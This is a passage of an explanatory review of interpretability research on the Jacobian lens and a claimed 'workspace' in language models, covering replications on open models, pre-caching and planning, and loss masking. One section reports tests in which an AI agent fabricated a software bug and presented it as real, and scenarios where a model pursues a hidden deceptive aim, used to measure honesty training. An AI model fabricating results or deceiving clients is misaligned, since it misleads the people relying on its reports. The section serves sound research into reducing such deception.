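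In a new finding, the team saw four Chinese tokens in Qwen's readout when the genre or context of a text was unclear. Each token expresses a whole phrase, such as "what does this mean" or "this sentence". They appeared, for example, at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", which could be prose or verse. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explains the pun, but when the team steered against the four tokens, Qwen praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The evidence that the tokens matter causally is still thin, because the team tested only two hand-picked prompts per category, and ablating the tokens had little effect.

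Nanda concludes that models have a "cognitive space", a working memory for the intermediate results of a single pass through the layers, and that the Jacobian lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. Nanda declines to judge whether this space resembles a global workspace and considers that claim the least interesting in the paper.

### Other tests on open models

The ordinary transformer in Wang and Reid's study of looped models was the same Qwen model. They fitted the lens on 1,000 passages and ran eleven types of experiment from the original study. The table compares the main results.

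| Experiment | Claude | Qwen, Nanda | Qwen, Wang and Reid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report follows a swap (top five) | 59–88% | Weak positive effect | 69% |
| Answer follows a swap of the unspoken step | 54–70% | Weak effect | 52% |
| One swap works across different questions | 40% of 192 trials | Not reported | 42% of 192 trials |
| Model holds a concept in mind on instruction | Yes, depending on wording | Moderate success | 0.38, against 0.07 in the control |
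| Model names an injected concept | Most trials | Not reported | Never |
| Blended input switches abruptly | Yes | Not reported | Yes |

The match on flexible reuse matters most, because the lens does not guarantee that property. The 52% in the second row is better than it looks, since Qwen answered only 63% of those questions correctly without any swap.

The injection experiment failed on Qwen, where no injected concept rose above rank 173 in the vocabulary even at the best strength. Of the three models Wang and Reid tested, only Ouro named injected concepts, ranking the right word first in 31% of cases. Wang and Reid connect this with Ouro's training, which requires a readable prediction at the end of every loop. But Claude names injected concepts without looping, so such training can't be the only way to acquire the ability.

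Wang and Reid also measured a much lower capacity in Qwen, whose readout held an average of 0.7 words from a list, or 2.0 when they counted with sparse decomposition. They compare this with 25 for Claude, but that figure counts lens vectors. The equivalent for Claude is about six words, so the gap is real but smaller than it appears in their table.

The difference between the two Qwen replications is more likely to come from the choice of test questions than from the number of passages, which probably had little effect. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses to Qwen3-VL-8B, which also processes images, using between 1 and 1,000 prompts. Early and late layers already looked different with one prompt, and the pattern with 100 prompts closely resembled the pattern with 1,000.

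The strongest evidence against a central role for the J-space comes from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They studied what a model does when someone gives it an answer. In one example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15 and a calculator gives 137, but the correct answer is 127. They took one run in which the model adopted the proposed number and another in which it did not, then transplanted all or part of the second run's state into the first, at the position that mattered for the decision and over a band of layers. The J-space part consisted of up to 25 lens vectors, as in the original study.

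| State transplanted | Llama-3.1-8B adopts the number | Qwen3-8B adopts the number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Whole state | 0 | 13 |
| J-space part only | 28 | 25 |
| Remainder only | 0 | 15 |

Exchanging the J-space part changed nothing in either model. Exchanging the remainder produced the full effect in Llama and 83% of it in Qwen. Llama's readout contained words such as "incorrectly" and "instead", but the decision did not depend on them.

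This looks like the reverse of the result for Claude, where the J-space part had most of the influence, but the experiments differ. Gurnee and colleagues scaled the two parts to the same size before swapping them, while Kawada and Kellis left each at its natural size, which gives the larger remainder an advantage. This difference in scaling can't be the whole explanation, because the J-space part still had no effect when Kawada and Kellis built it from up to 200 lens vectors. The lens may also represent the numbers badly. Nanda notes that many models split a number into separate digits, in which case no single lens vector stands for 137.

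Adopting a supplied answer may also be a routine operation, more like copying than reasoning, in which case the theory would not expect it to need a workspace. In a related test with logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked to judge it, then adopted every one of them when asked to solve the puzzle. But this defence of the theory was offered only after the results were known, and the experiment still rules out the claim that all consequential decisions pass through the J-space.

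### The lens is built to find words

The simplest objection is that the approach is circular. The Jacobian lens selects directions that promote words, so it returns words whatever the model is doing. This explains why the J-space looks verbal and why swaps change what a model reports. Ostrow and colleagues showed that the J-space's small share of variance can also be explained without a workspace.

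It also explains some failed swaps. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied the lens to Mamba models, which carry a compressed memory from token to token instead of using attention. In one type of test, they replaced an unspoken "Brazil" with "Mexico" in a question about language. The model should then have answered "Spanish", but edits of this type often made it say the swapped-in word instead. In those trials, the lens vector only promoted its own word.

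The objection does not explain why the lens finds the right words. *MicroLens* examined a model's states before the model wrote out any reasoning, using only questions it went on to answer correctly. On questions that required retrieving facts, the correct answer ranked first somewhere in the readout in 92% of cases, and a plausible wrong answer did so in at most 5%. On puzzles about ordering, the correct answer ranked first in only 5% of cases, less often than the wrong one. The readout therefore depends on what the model has worked out so far.

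Circularity also doesn't explain reasoning and reuse. *J-Space* responds that a link with report is unsurprising given how the lens works, and that the discovery was finding the other properties in the same representations. For example, when replacing France with China makes a model say "Beijing", the lens vector for China has promoted a word other than "China".

There is a more sophisticated version of the objection, which Nanda considers. Suppose that the vector for each capital is the vector for its country plus a fixed offset c, so that Paris = France + c and Beijing = China + c. Replacing France with China then adds

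China − France = (Beijing − c) − (Paris − c) = Beijing − Paris

to the state. This is exactly the change that replaces one answer with the other, so the model would say "Beijing" without looking anything up. Similar offsets for languages and continents would produce the right answers to those questions as well. Even the successful country swaps are therefore not conclusive evidence of a shared representation that different operations read.

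In Claude, swapping the unspoken step takes effect earlier than the other swap. This is evidence against exact offsets, which would make the two swaps the same intervention at every layer. In Qwen, Nanda found that the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so a partial shortcut of this kind remains possible there.

Claude's arithmetic is harder to explain this way. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, replacing the intermediate sum, 21, with 63 changed the answer from 49 to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the number vectors simply added up like numbers, the answer would have risen by 42, to 91. But arithmetic is one of the areas where Nanda's replication failed, so the best evidence against the shortcut comes from Claude.

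### Training favours word-like directions

A related objection is that pretraining rewards a network only for the words it predicts, so one might expect its internal directions to line up with words whether or not it has a workspace.

Nanda offers a mechanism for this. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and other facts at the name, before it is clear which will be needed. Many circuits may later use "basketball", and it is efficient for them to share one direction for it, which could be almost any direction. But some of those circuits simply output the word, and over many training steps their influence moves the shared direction towards the one that promotes "basketball" in the output, while other influences tend to cancel out.

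This would explain why an unspoken concept has a direction that matches a word, and why even the uncorrected logit lens can often read it. It may also explain why English words appear when Claude answers in Chinese, if English is the language the model most often has to produce. (Nanda adds that English tokens might rank high for a duller reason, namely that their output vectors are longer.)

The looped models provide some support. Training applies the output matrix after every loop in Ouro and after varying numbers of loops in Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, so both should have more word-like states than Qwen. When Wang and Reid removed the lens vector for the answer, Qwen still gave 53% of its previously correct answers, Ouro 19% and Huginn none.

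But models with more word-like states did not reuse them more flexibly. The same swap worked across different questions in 42% of trials for Qwen, 38% for Ouro and 13% for Huginn. Huginn's figure is low partly because it answers only 44% of the questions correctly to begin with. Still, the pressure to produce words seems to determine the format of the representations more than it determines what the model can do with them.

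Nanda's argument also assumes that many circuits share a direction, which is most of what a workspace requires. It explains why the shared directions are word-like, but not why a model uses them for some tasks and not others. For example, Claude always has a lens vector for "forty", but the line count appears on it mainly when Claude is asked about it.

### What the logit lens had already shown

Researchers had found meaningful words in middle layers long before the Jacobian lens. Ostrow and colleagues list several results from the logit lens and the tuned lens: predictions form gradually over the layers, multilingual models pass through something close to English before they produce another language, and false examples in a prompt push the prediction toward a wrong answer only after a critical layer.

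*J-Space* points out that Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The logit lens can also find unspoken steps, as it did with "spider" in Gemma-3-4B, although only in the later layers. On the retrieval questions in *MicroLens*, before the model wrote any reasoning, the logit lens ranked the answer first in 89% of cases, almost as often as the Jacobian lens did.

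The Jacobian lens improves on the older logit lens more in some models than in others. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined language models that answer a two-step question and then see other models' answers. In two Qwen models, the Jacobian lens detected the unspoken step many layers earlier than the logit lens did. In Gemma it had little advantage. Llama-3.1-8B lay in between. When the other models agreed with Llama, the Jacobian lens scored 0.52 over the chosen layers and the logit lens scored 0.07. The advantage was smaller or absent when Llama switched to the answer of a disagreeing majority.

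*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models have only 124 million and 355 million parameters. The test scored each lens on how well it predicted the model's next token and the few tokens after that. A lens that correctly showed "spider" while the model was about to write "eight" would have scored badly, so the result is weak evidence about how well either lens reveals steps the model doesn't write out. The post also notes that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Wang and Reid found that the Jacobian lens did better in the middle of Qwen, even at predicting the next token. It gave that token an average probability of 0.019, compared with 0.003 for the logit lens.

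The earlier work accounts for much of what the readouts show, so less of the discovery is new. It also makes the readouts more credible, because different methods agree. The logit-lens readouts do not explain two results that required interventions: the J-space part of a concept had more influence than the rest in Claude, and swapping the language changed the answers to questions but not the language Claude wrote in.

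### A workspace or just intermediate variables

One can accept all the results without using the word "workspace". A model that solves a multi-step problem in one pass has to store its intermediate results where later layers can read them. Nanda expected to find such a store for this reason alone. The store explains the unspoken "spider", the order in which 21 and 42 appear, and why changing one of them changes the answer. If many circuits need the same result, it also explains why they share a direction.

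"Intermediate variables used by later layers" is too broad a description of the J-space, though. Claude uses a line's width to decide where to break it, so the width is an intermediate variable in that task, but changing it in the J-space does not move the breaks. The states that determined whether Llama adopted a proposed answer were also intermediate variables, and Kawada and Kellis found them outside the J-space. Any account has to explain why some variables are in the shared format and others are not.

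Directed control is also hard to explain with the plain description. When Claude copies a sentence while thinking of citrus fruits, no later step of the copying needs "orange". Nanda was surprised by this result and has no mechanism to explain it. Both replications on Qwen found some control of this kind, so it isn't unique to Claude.

However, Wang and Reid got a null result when they named a category and asked the model to think of a member they hadn't mentioned. They attribute this to the lens, which they say can't detect concepts the model isn't using, but Qwen may just be worse at the task.

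"Working memory" covers most of what researchers have found in open models: a shared format, reuse across questions and some control by instructions. "Global workspace" adds that contents compete for entry and that the model broadcasts the winners widely. Qwen's abrupt switch between blended inputs fits that description, but a network can produce such a switch without a workspace. Nanda grants that the workspace hypothesis seemed to make useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into such matches afterwards.

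### Findings that rest on Claude alone

Several of the results that go furthest beyond a simple working memory have no counterpart in these replications, or have failed there:

- Claude names concepts that researchers inject during the user's turn. In Qwen, the closest comparison, this failed.
- The J-space part of a concept has more influence on reports and answers than the remainder. The nearest test on open models, by Kawada and Kellis, gave the opposite result on a different task.
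- Swaps of intermediate numbers and planned rhymes change the later steps in the expected way. The arithmetic and poetry tests failed in Nanda's replication.
- A small set of attention heads does much of the copying of J-space contents. None of the replications tested this.
- Suppressing the whole J-space harms some kinds of task far more than others. Wang and Reid removed ten lens vectors at a time in Qwen, which kept 64% of its correct answers, against 97% in a control, but they did not repeat the comparison across fourteen tasks.

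The change that chat training makes to the J-space during the user's message also belongs on this list. In the closest test on an open model, Wang and Reid compared Ouro with a version trained further on about 8.3 million reasoning examples. Most results stayed within a few points, and both versions named injected concepts equally often. After the further training, the switch between blended inputs was sharper, and the name of a passage's language now appeared in the readout equally often whether or not the question depended on it. Further training can therefore leave most of the structure intact and still change when a concept appears, but the comparison did not separate the user's text from the assistant's.

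## How a model prepares for text it has not reached

If "danger" appears in a model's internal state during the user's message and then influences the reply, the model has computed it many tokens before using it. Pretraining can teach a model to do this, even though it scores each position only on the prediction of the next token. Later positions use information from earlier ones through attention, so an error at a later position can change what the model learns to compute at an earlier one.

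### How a later error reaches an earlier state

Let L_j be the loss at position j, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Training reduces the total loss L, the sum of L_j over all positions. To do so, it works out how L would respond to a small change in each internal state. For the residual stream at layer ℓ and position s, this gradient is

∂L/∂h(ℓ, s) = ∂L_s/∂h(ℓ, s) + Σ ∂L_j/∂h(ℓ, s), with the sum over all j > s

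The present term, ∂L_s/∂h(ℓ, s), measures the effect on the prediction at position s. The later terms measure the effects on all the predictions after it.

Suppose strengthening a feature of the state by one unit raises the loss at s by 0.10 but lowers the loss at each of three later positions by 0.05. The total loss changes by 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so training will strengthen the feature even though it makes the model slightly worse at predicting the next token.

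*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses the term pre-caching for when a model computes something at the present token because it will help at later ones, even if it is useless or harmful now. The rival explanation, which the paper calls breadcrumbs, is that the features that help most with the next token also help with later ones, so the model computes them without any training pressure to prepare for later tokens. For instance, a model may have to work out that a story is about a soldier to predict its next word, and this stays useful for many sentences.

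Both explanations predict that early states will contain information about later text, so finding such information can't decide between them.

### Training without the later terms

Wu and colleagues separated the two explanations using myopic training, which removes the later terms from the gradient. Later positions could still read earlier states, but their losses no longer affected how the model learned to compute those states. The myopia gap, which is the increase in loss over normal training, measures how much a model gains from pre-caching.

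They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching helps. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number x and a switch. It had to output x if the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers if it was on. The sine of the current number is therefore never useful at its own position, but computing it there makes the later sum easy, because computing ten sines at once in the last layer is hard.

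Normally trained models did compute the sine early. A linear probe could read it from the state after the first layer, and the probe could not have computed it from x alone, because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the loss (divided by that rate) was 0.003 with normal training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Normally trained models still pre-cached when the switch was on only 1% of the time, even though about 90% of the sines they compute at that rate go unused (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

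Natural language gave a different result. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps about 94% of that reduction, all but 0.12. In another test, a model that could read the normal model's earlier states, and only had to predict the next token, had a loss just 0.02 lower than the normal model's. So preparing for later tokens made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models carry forward.

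They also found that the gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because they started from normally trained Pythia models instead of training them from scratch. Those models may already have relied on pre-caching, so part of the gap could come from adjusting to the new training. In both experiments, the passages were 64 tokens long, which is too short for the kind of preparation that might help in a long conversation.

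### What newer work adds

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a third way for a feature to arise, which they call circuit sharing. Every position uses the same weights, so a circuit that training builds for some positions also runs at others where its result helps predict neither the next token nor later ones. For any given state, they split the gradient of the weights exactly into three parts. The direct part passes through that state to the next-token prediction, the pre-cached part passes through it to later predictions, and the shared part doesn't pass through it.

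Rofin and colleagues applied this to a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, but probes can still recover their contents from the model's state, though less accurately than for squares that matter. To find out why, they repeated the training run with the same data in the same order and measured at each step how far each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final representation of a square. For the irrelevant squares, the direct part had an influence indistinguishable from zero. The pre-cached part had a positive influence (95% interval 0.55 to 3.05), and the shared part probably had a larger one (2.93 to 9.91).

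So a feature that doesn't help predict the next token may not be there to prepare for later text. The same is true of features in a user's message. Even if chat training puts no loss on the user's tokens, which removes the present term there, an assessment of danger at those tokens could come either from the later terms or from a circuit that training built for other text.

Rofin and colleagues also found that pre-caching can matter much more in language than the GPT-2 result suggests. They trained very small models on simple children's stories, again in passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76. The data and models differ from those of Wu and colleagues, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable, but this one is clearly not negligible. Probes for parts of speech and sentence structure worked about equally well on both kinds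 of model, so grammar hardly depended on pre-caching. Pre-caching did have a marked influence on one feature, the model's representation of how far into the original story a passage came.

A toy task shows why some computations need pre-caching. The model reads random tokens and then has to produce the token that most often followed "A". One attention step can mark each token right after an "A", and a second can count the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict anything at the positions where the model makes them, so myopic models never learned to make them and failed the task.

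For a large model, repeating the training run is too expensive. Rofin and colleagues instead removed individual features from Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and compared the effects on its predictions:

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the prediction of the next token)

A high Q means that a feature mostly serves later positions. Features with very high or very low Q were more often about code or other formal structure than those in between. Strengthening high-Q features made the model write more code and punctuation.

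Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict, from the current state, tokens up to five places beyond the next one. If pre-caching made those tokens predictable, the map should have relied on high-Q features. It relied more on low-Q features, which mainly serve the next token. They take this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs, rather than pre-caching, make upcoming tokens predictable.

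This fits with the large gap on children's stories if pre-cached content often doesn't specify a particular word. For example, a state that records which bracket is still open in a program can be essential later without revealing the token five positions ahead. However, Q describes only the finished model, so it can't show why training produced a feature.

### Three grades of evidence

For a claim that a model prepares a particular piece of text, three results would count, each stronger than the one before:

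1. Researchers can decode the later content from an earlier state.
2. Changing the earlier state changes the later content to match.
3. The change also alters the words the model writes on the way there, so that they lead up to the new content.

A later word may be decodable from a model's internal state only because the two are associated, or because information the model computed for the current word also helps predict later ones ("breadcrumbs"). Intervening on the state can show that it affects the later text, but a state that only makes one word more likely would also have this effect once the word fits. If the intervention also changes the words leading up to that point, the model is using the later content to decide what to write now, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by planning.

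An example from Gurnee and colleagues reaches the third grade. They gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," to complete as a rhyming couplet, and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The Jacobian lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. This meets the first condition only weakly, because a line about a marching soldier might activate "fight" whether or not the model had chosen it as the rhyme.

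They then swapped the lens vector for "fight" with the one for "light", and "coming fight" became "morning light". The new ending meets the second condition. The evidence for the third is the change from "coming" to "morning". If the vector for "light" had only made the model output that word as soon as possible, the model would have written "light" where "coming" had been. Instead it wrote "morning", which suits "light", and put the rhyme after it.

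The example doesn't show when the model settled on the rhyme. The swap acted at every token position, including the one just before the adjective, so the state at the start of the line may have contributed little. Both the old word and the new one rhyme with "night", so the swap didn't test whether the model can find a new rhyme on its own. The rhyming prompts failed in Nanda's replication on Qwen.

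Anthropic's earlier study of planning in poems, part of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), is more informative about timing. It found that candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Together, the two studies are good evidence that Claude chooses some rhymes in advance and writes towards them.

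Even so, they don't show that pre-caching produced the planned rhyme. If "light" helps the model choose "morning", it is useful for predicting the next token, so the present term of the gradient could have been enough to train it. A state counts as planning because of what it does in the finished model, and as pre-caching because of which part of the gradient trained it.

### Predicting a whole reply from the prompt

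A rhyme is at most a line away, but Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for preparation of whole replies in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict properties that can be seen only in the full reply, using the state from which the model produces the reply's first token. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with the corresponding base models.

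| Property of the reply | Result expected without any information |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Zero correlation |
| Number of reasoning steps in a solution to a maths problem | Zero correlation |
| Which of four animals appears in a story | 25% correct |
| Which of five answers the model gives after explaining its reasoning | 20% correct |
| Whether the model's answer to a hard question is right | 50% correct |
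| Whether the model's verdict on a factual statement is right | 50% correct |

The probes did significantly better than these baselines on all six properties. They predicted better from the chat models' states than from the base models' states, particularly for length and number of steps. They also predicted better from larger models within each model family. Accuracy fell when Dong and colleagues trained a probe on one set of prompts and tested it on another, but it stayed above the baseline.

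However, beating these baselines does not show that the model is planning. A request for an essay gets a longer reply than a request for a definition, and a complicated maths problem takes more steps than a simple one. A probe can use these features of the prompt even if the model has prepared nothing. Similarly, a probe could predict a wrong answer from a state that represents the question as obscure.

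Dong and colleagues had each model always pick its most likely next token, so every prompt had exactly one reply. Any property of the reply was therefore also a property of the prompt, and a sufficiently powerful reader who knew the model could in principle have predicted it from the text alone. So the probes show only how easily the information can be extracted from the model's state. Dong and colleagues reply that the model must have computed something, because small probes, with at most 128 hidden units, were enough and accuracy rose over the layers for some properties. But the model could have computed a better description of the prompt rather than a plan for its reply.

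A stronger baseline would be a probe of the same size trained on the states of an unrelated model that had read the same prompt. One could also sample many answers to each prompt and test whether the model's state just after the first few tokens of an answer predicts which animal that story will contain. Of the six properties, the animal is probably the most likely to be a real choice by the model, because a request for a story often leaves it open.

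Dong and colleagues also tracked how accurate the predictions were through the reply for two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer. Accuracy was high at the start, lower in the middle and higher again towards the end. They interpret the dip as a phase in which the model concentrates on the next few words. A simpler explanation is that they had trained the probes on the state at the end of the prompt, so the probes may have missed the same information when it was later present in a different form. Another is that the model may not have carried the decision forward, because attention can retrieve it from the end of the prompt.

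One of their results bears on whether preparation has to take place in a workspace. When they asked models to estimate the length of their own replies, base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true length, and most chat models did only slightly better. Yet probes could predict the length from the models' states, so a model may contain information about its reply that it can't report, which would put that information outside a workspace. The comparison isn't quite fair, because training gives models little practice in counting tokens, and a probe can learn the right scale from examples.

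How far ahead this information reaches seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) took the computation a model does before it writes anything, compressed it into a short code, and measured how much information the code carried about each later token. When the text came from a formal grammar, the code mainly carried information about the first few tokens. When the task was to find a path, it also carried a comparatively large amount about tokens further on. This makes sense, since one wrong early turn can make the goal unreachable, while a grammatical sentence can usually continue in many ways.

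These results are all of the first grade, because the researchers decoded information without changing it. To get a result of the second grade, Dong and colleagues would have to alter the state at the end of the prompt so that the probe predicts a different animal, then check whether that animal appears in the story.

### Training on a turn that never comes

Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on text that would come later in a conversation and looked for changes earlier on, a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They reasoned that if a model's reasoning uses representations of what it could output, then training it on what to output in a possible later turn should change its reasoning before that turn.

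The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks, stopped each attempt at a random turn, and added a reflective question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" A copy of the model without this training wrote the answers using twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to give these answers without the principles. They computed the loss only on the tokens of the reflection, so the training never directly rewarded honest behaviour in the task itself.

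This case separates the gradient's present term from its later terms unusually cleanly. The task's tokens have no loss of their own, so the present term is missing there, but the reflection can still affect the states at those tokens through the later terms.

Nobody asked the model to reflect during the tests, and it never wrote a reflection. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an AI agent had looked for a software bug, found none and created one by editing the code. The model had to write a short progress report as that agent. Another language model scored each report from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. A second test used 100 scenarios in which the model was instructed to play a professional with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to increase the fees.

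After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens readout before the model began its report. To check whether they mattered, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second. The scores for dishonesty were as follows:

| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
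|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden deceptive aim | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the removal had no effect on the original model but cut the trained model's advantage over it from 0.18 to 0.03. In the second test, the removal also made the original model more deceptive, so the trained model's advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three quarters of the improvement in that test must therefore depend on something other than the 63 words.

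The result shows that training a model on a possible later turn can change its states before that turn, and that these states can affect behaviour even if the turn never occurs. This matters for chat models because many replies are possible at any point in a user's message, and training on replies could leave traces in the model's states whichever reply it eventually gives. The first test also supports the idea that the same representations are used for report and for silent reasoning.

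This experiment doesn't prove that the model plans. A plan is for something the model is going to do, and in the tests it had no reflection to prepare. The words in the readout changed a progress report, which isn't the text the model was trained to write. They may work more like a lasting disposition to consider honesty than like a draft of a later answer. The experiment also shows what this additional training can put into a model, and ordinary chat training may not do the same.

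The later terms may not be responsible. Training a model to write about honesty in the reflection could, through circuit sharing, make concepts of honesty more active everywhere, including in the task before it. Myopic training could separate the two explanations. If the experiment were repeated with the gradient blocked from the reflection's loss to the states of the task, any remaining gain in honesty would have to come from the shared weights.

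## Assistant reactions and answers that appear during the user's text

Like counterfactual reflection training, ordinary chat training often computes the loss on only part of the text. Developers compute it on the assistant's replies but not on the user's messages, a practice called loss masking. This could produce the change that Gurnee and colleagues suspect, in which post-training makes the model use its states at user tokens for the assistant's thoughts.

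### What masking changes

Masking relies on the labels that separate the speakers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, these labels traditionally distinguish the system, user and assistant roles.

How common masking is depends on the type of training. Pretraining doesn't use it. Reinforcement learning masks the user's text automatically, because it rewards only text that the model wrote. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from sample replies, developers can mask the user's text, as Meta did for Llama 2, or train on both sides of the conversation. Gurnee and colleagues describe masking for reflection training but not for Claude's ordinary chat training, where it is a plausible assumption.

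Suppose that representing a danger at some user token raises the loss on the next word by 0.10, because the representation takes up room in the model's state, and lowers the total loss on the reply by 0.06. Pretraining counts both losses, so the representation raises the total by 0.04 and training weakens it. If developers mask the user's text so that only the loss on the reply counts, training strengthens the representation.

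Masking allows this change but does not guarantee it. Chat training starts from a model that already predicts users' words, and the mask removes the reward for doing so without adding a penalty. The same weights must also keep predicting the next word during the assistant's turn, which helps preserve the old circuits. A chat model may therefore still predict the user's next words while also representing the assistant's reactions. Those reactions could also come from circuits that training built for the assistant's turn and that happen to run on user text too, as in the circuit sharing Rofin and colleagues described.

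### The same messages in two models

Gurnee and colleagues gave the same messages to a production version of Claude and to its base model. They also wrote a version of the Tylenol message with a standard dose, and they read both models at the word "is" in each version.

| Dose in the message | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 mg | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
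| 8000 mg | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" | "pain", "now", "feels" |

The two messages differ only in the dose, so a general association between painkillers and warnings can't explain the words in the post-trained model. The base model's readout was the same for both doses and followed what the user was describing. In its summary, Anthropic interprets this readout as a model of the user and reports that the warnings appeared there only once the base model began writing its reply.

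Gurnee and colleagues wrote three sets of messages to check whether the pattern holds more widely. For each set, they looked for words that the messages did not contain.

| Set | Messages | Example | Words they looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | 9 | The user asks how to preserve a late relative's letters | "sorry", "loss", "grief", "sympathy" |
| Unnoticed danger | 10 | The user describes sanding old paint without a respirator | "danger", "unsafe", "warning", "toxic" |
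| Withheld answer | 7 | The user asks the model to think of an item from a category and not reveal it yet | The item that the model later names |

These words ranked at the top of the readout in both models during the reply. During the user's message, they ranked at or near the top in the post-trained model but usually lower in the base model.

### What the score measures

For each token, Gurnee and colleagues took a word's median rank over the workspace layers. The score of a whole turn is the best of these medians:

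score(turn) = lowest median rank of any listed word at any token in the turn

Taking the median over layers stops one odd layer from giving a word a good score, but taking the lowest value over a whole turn gives the word many chances to score well. Suppose an irrelevant word reaches the top ten at 1% of tokens. Four such words in a 60-token message have 240 chances, and if these were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens have similar states. Both models read the same messages, so this effect alone shouldn't favour either one, but it makes it risky to compare a user's message with a reply of a different length.

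The score also doesn't show where in a message a word appeared. "Danger" could rank first throughout most of the message or only at its last token, immediately before the reply. The sets contain only 26 messages in total, and the researchers picked the words for the first two sets by hand. The Tylenol example has a harmless version for comparison, with a dose of 1000 mg, but the researchers describe none for these messages.

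The base model may also be unable to predict what kind of reply will follow. In pretraining text, a message about a painkiller might be followed by another forum user's answer or by more from the same person. Until the assistant's label appears, a base model has less basis for preparing a careful assistant's reaction. Small cues can matter a lot to such models. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring its reasoning performance close to that of its counterpart after reinforcement learning. Different opening tokens also led to qualitatively different responses to safety-related requests. Part of the gap between the two versions of Claude may therefore come from how well each can predict the reply, not from states that masking freed.

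The lens may also miss things that the base model represents. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about a sleepless night and drinking vodka, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. A natural-language autoencoder, a system trained to turn internal states into written descriptions, indicated that Claude represented the user as Russian from the start of the message. The Jacobian lens showed no specifically Russian words before "vodka". Gurnee and colleagues caution that the autoencoder may be unreliable. If it was right here, a model can form an assessment of the user that the lens doesn't show, and the base model could have an assessment of the overdose that the lens missed.

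All these comparisons come from one pair of models. Outside researchers could repeat them on an open model using *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a Hugging Face collection of lenses from different stages of the model's training. According to its documentation, comparing the lenses directly can be misleading because much of each lens matrix only reflects how the residual stream passes information straight through. Even the lens for a network with random weights had a similarity of 0.509 to the lens for the fully trained one. Subtracting the part they share for this reason reduced the similarity to 0.008.

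### Understanding, reacting and planning

When "danger" appears in the readout during a user's message, the model may only have understood the message, including facts the user left unsaid. It may also be reacting, by judging the situation from the assistant's position, or planning, by deciding part of the reply in advance. Understanding would be useful whoever speaks next, while a reaction is specific to the assistant and a plan is specific to one reply.

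In the Tylenol example, understanding is enough to explain "dangerous" and "unsafe", because the danger is a fact about the dose. The base model evidently has access to this fact too, since warnings appear in its readout once it starts the reply. But the user doesn't know about the danger, so a model predicting the user's next words does better to follow the user's relief. The two models therefore differ in which facts are active at that point, and those active in the post-trained model are the ones that matter to the assistant, which is some evidence for a reaction. "WARNING" fits a reaction best, although manufacturers also print it on medicine packets. The messages about unnoticed danger add only a little evidence, because words such as "toxic" could describe the old paint itself as well as a reaction to it.

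The bereavement messages are harder to interpret. "Loss" and "grief" describe the user's situation, while "sorry" and "sympathy" describe a response to it, and the score uses whichever of the four ranks best. "Sorry" is also ambiguous, because in one example both models wrote "I'm sorry for your loss", so the word could be a reaction or an early trace of the reply. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda favours the explanation that grief appears in the readout because the model understands the message, and describes it as a summary of the sentence that the model stores at the full stop.

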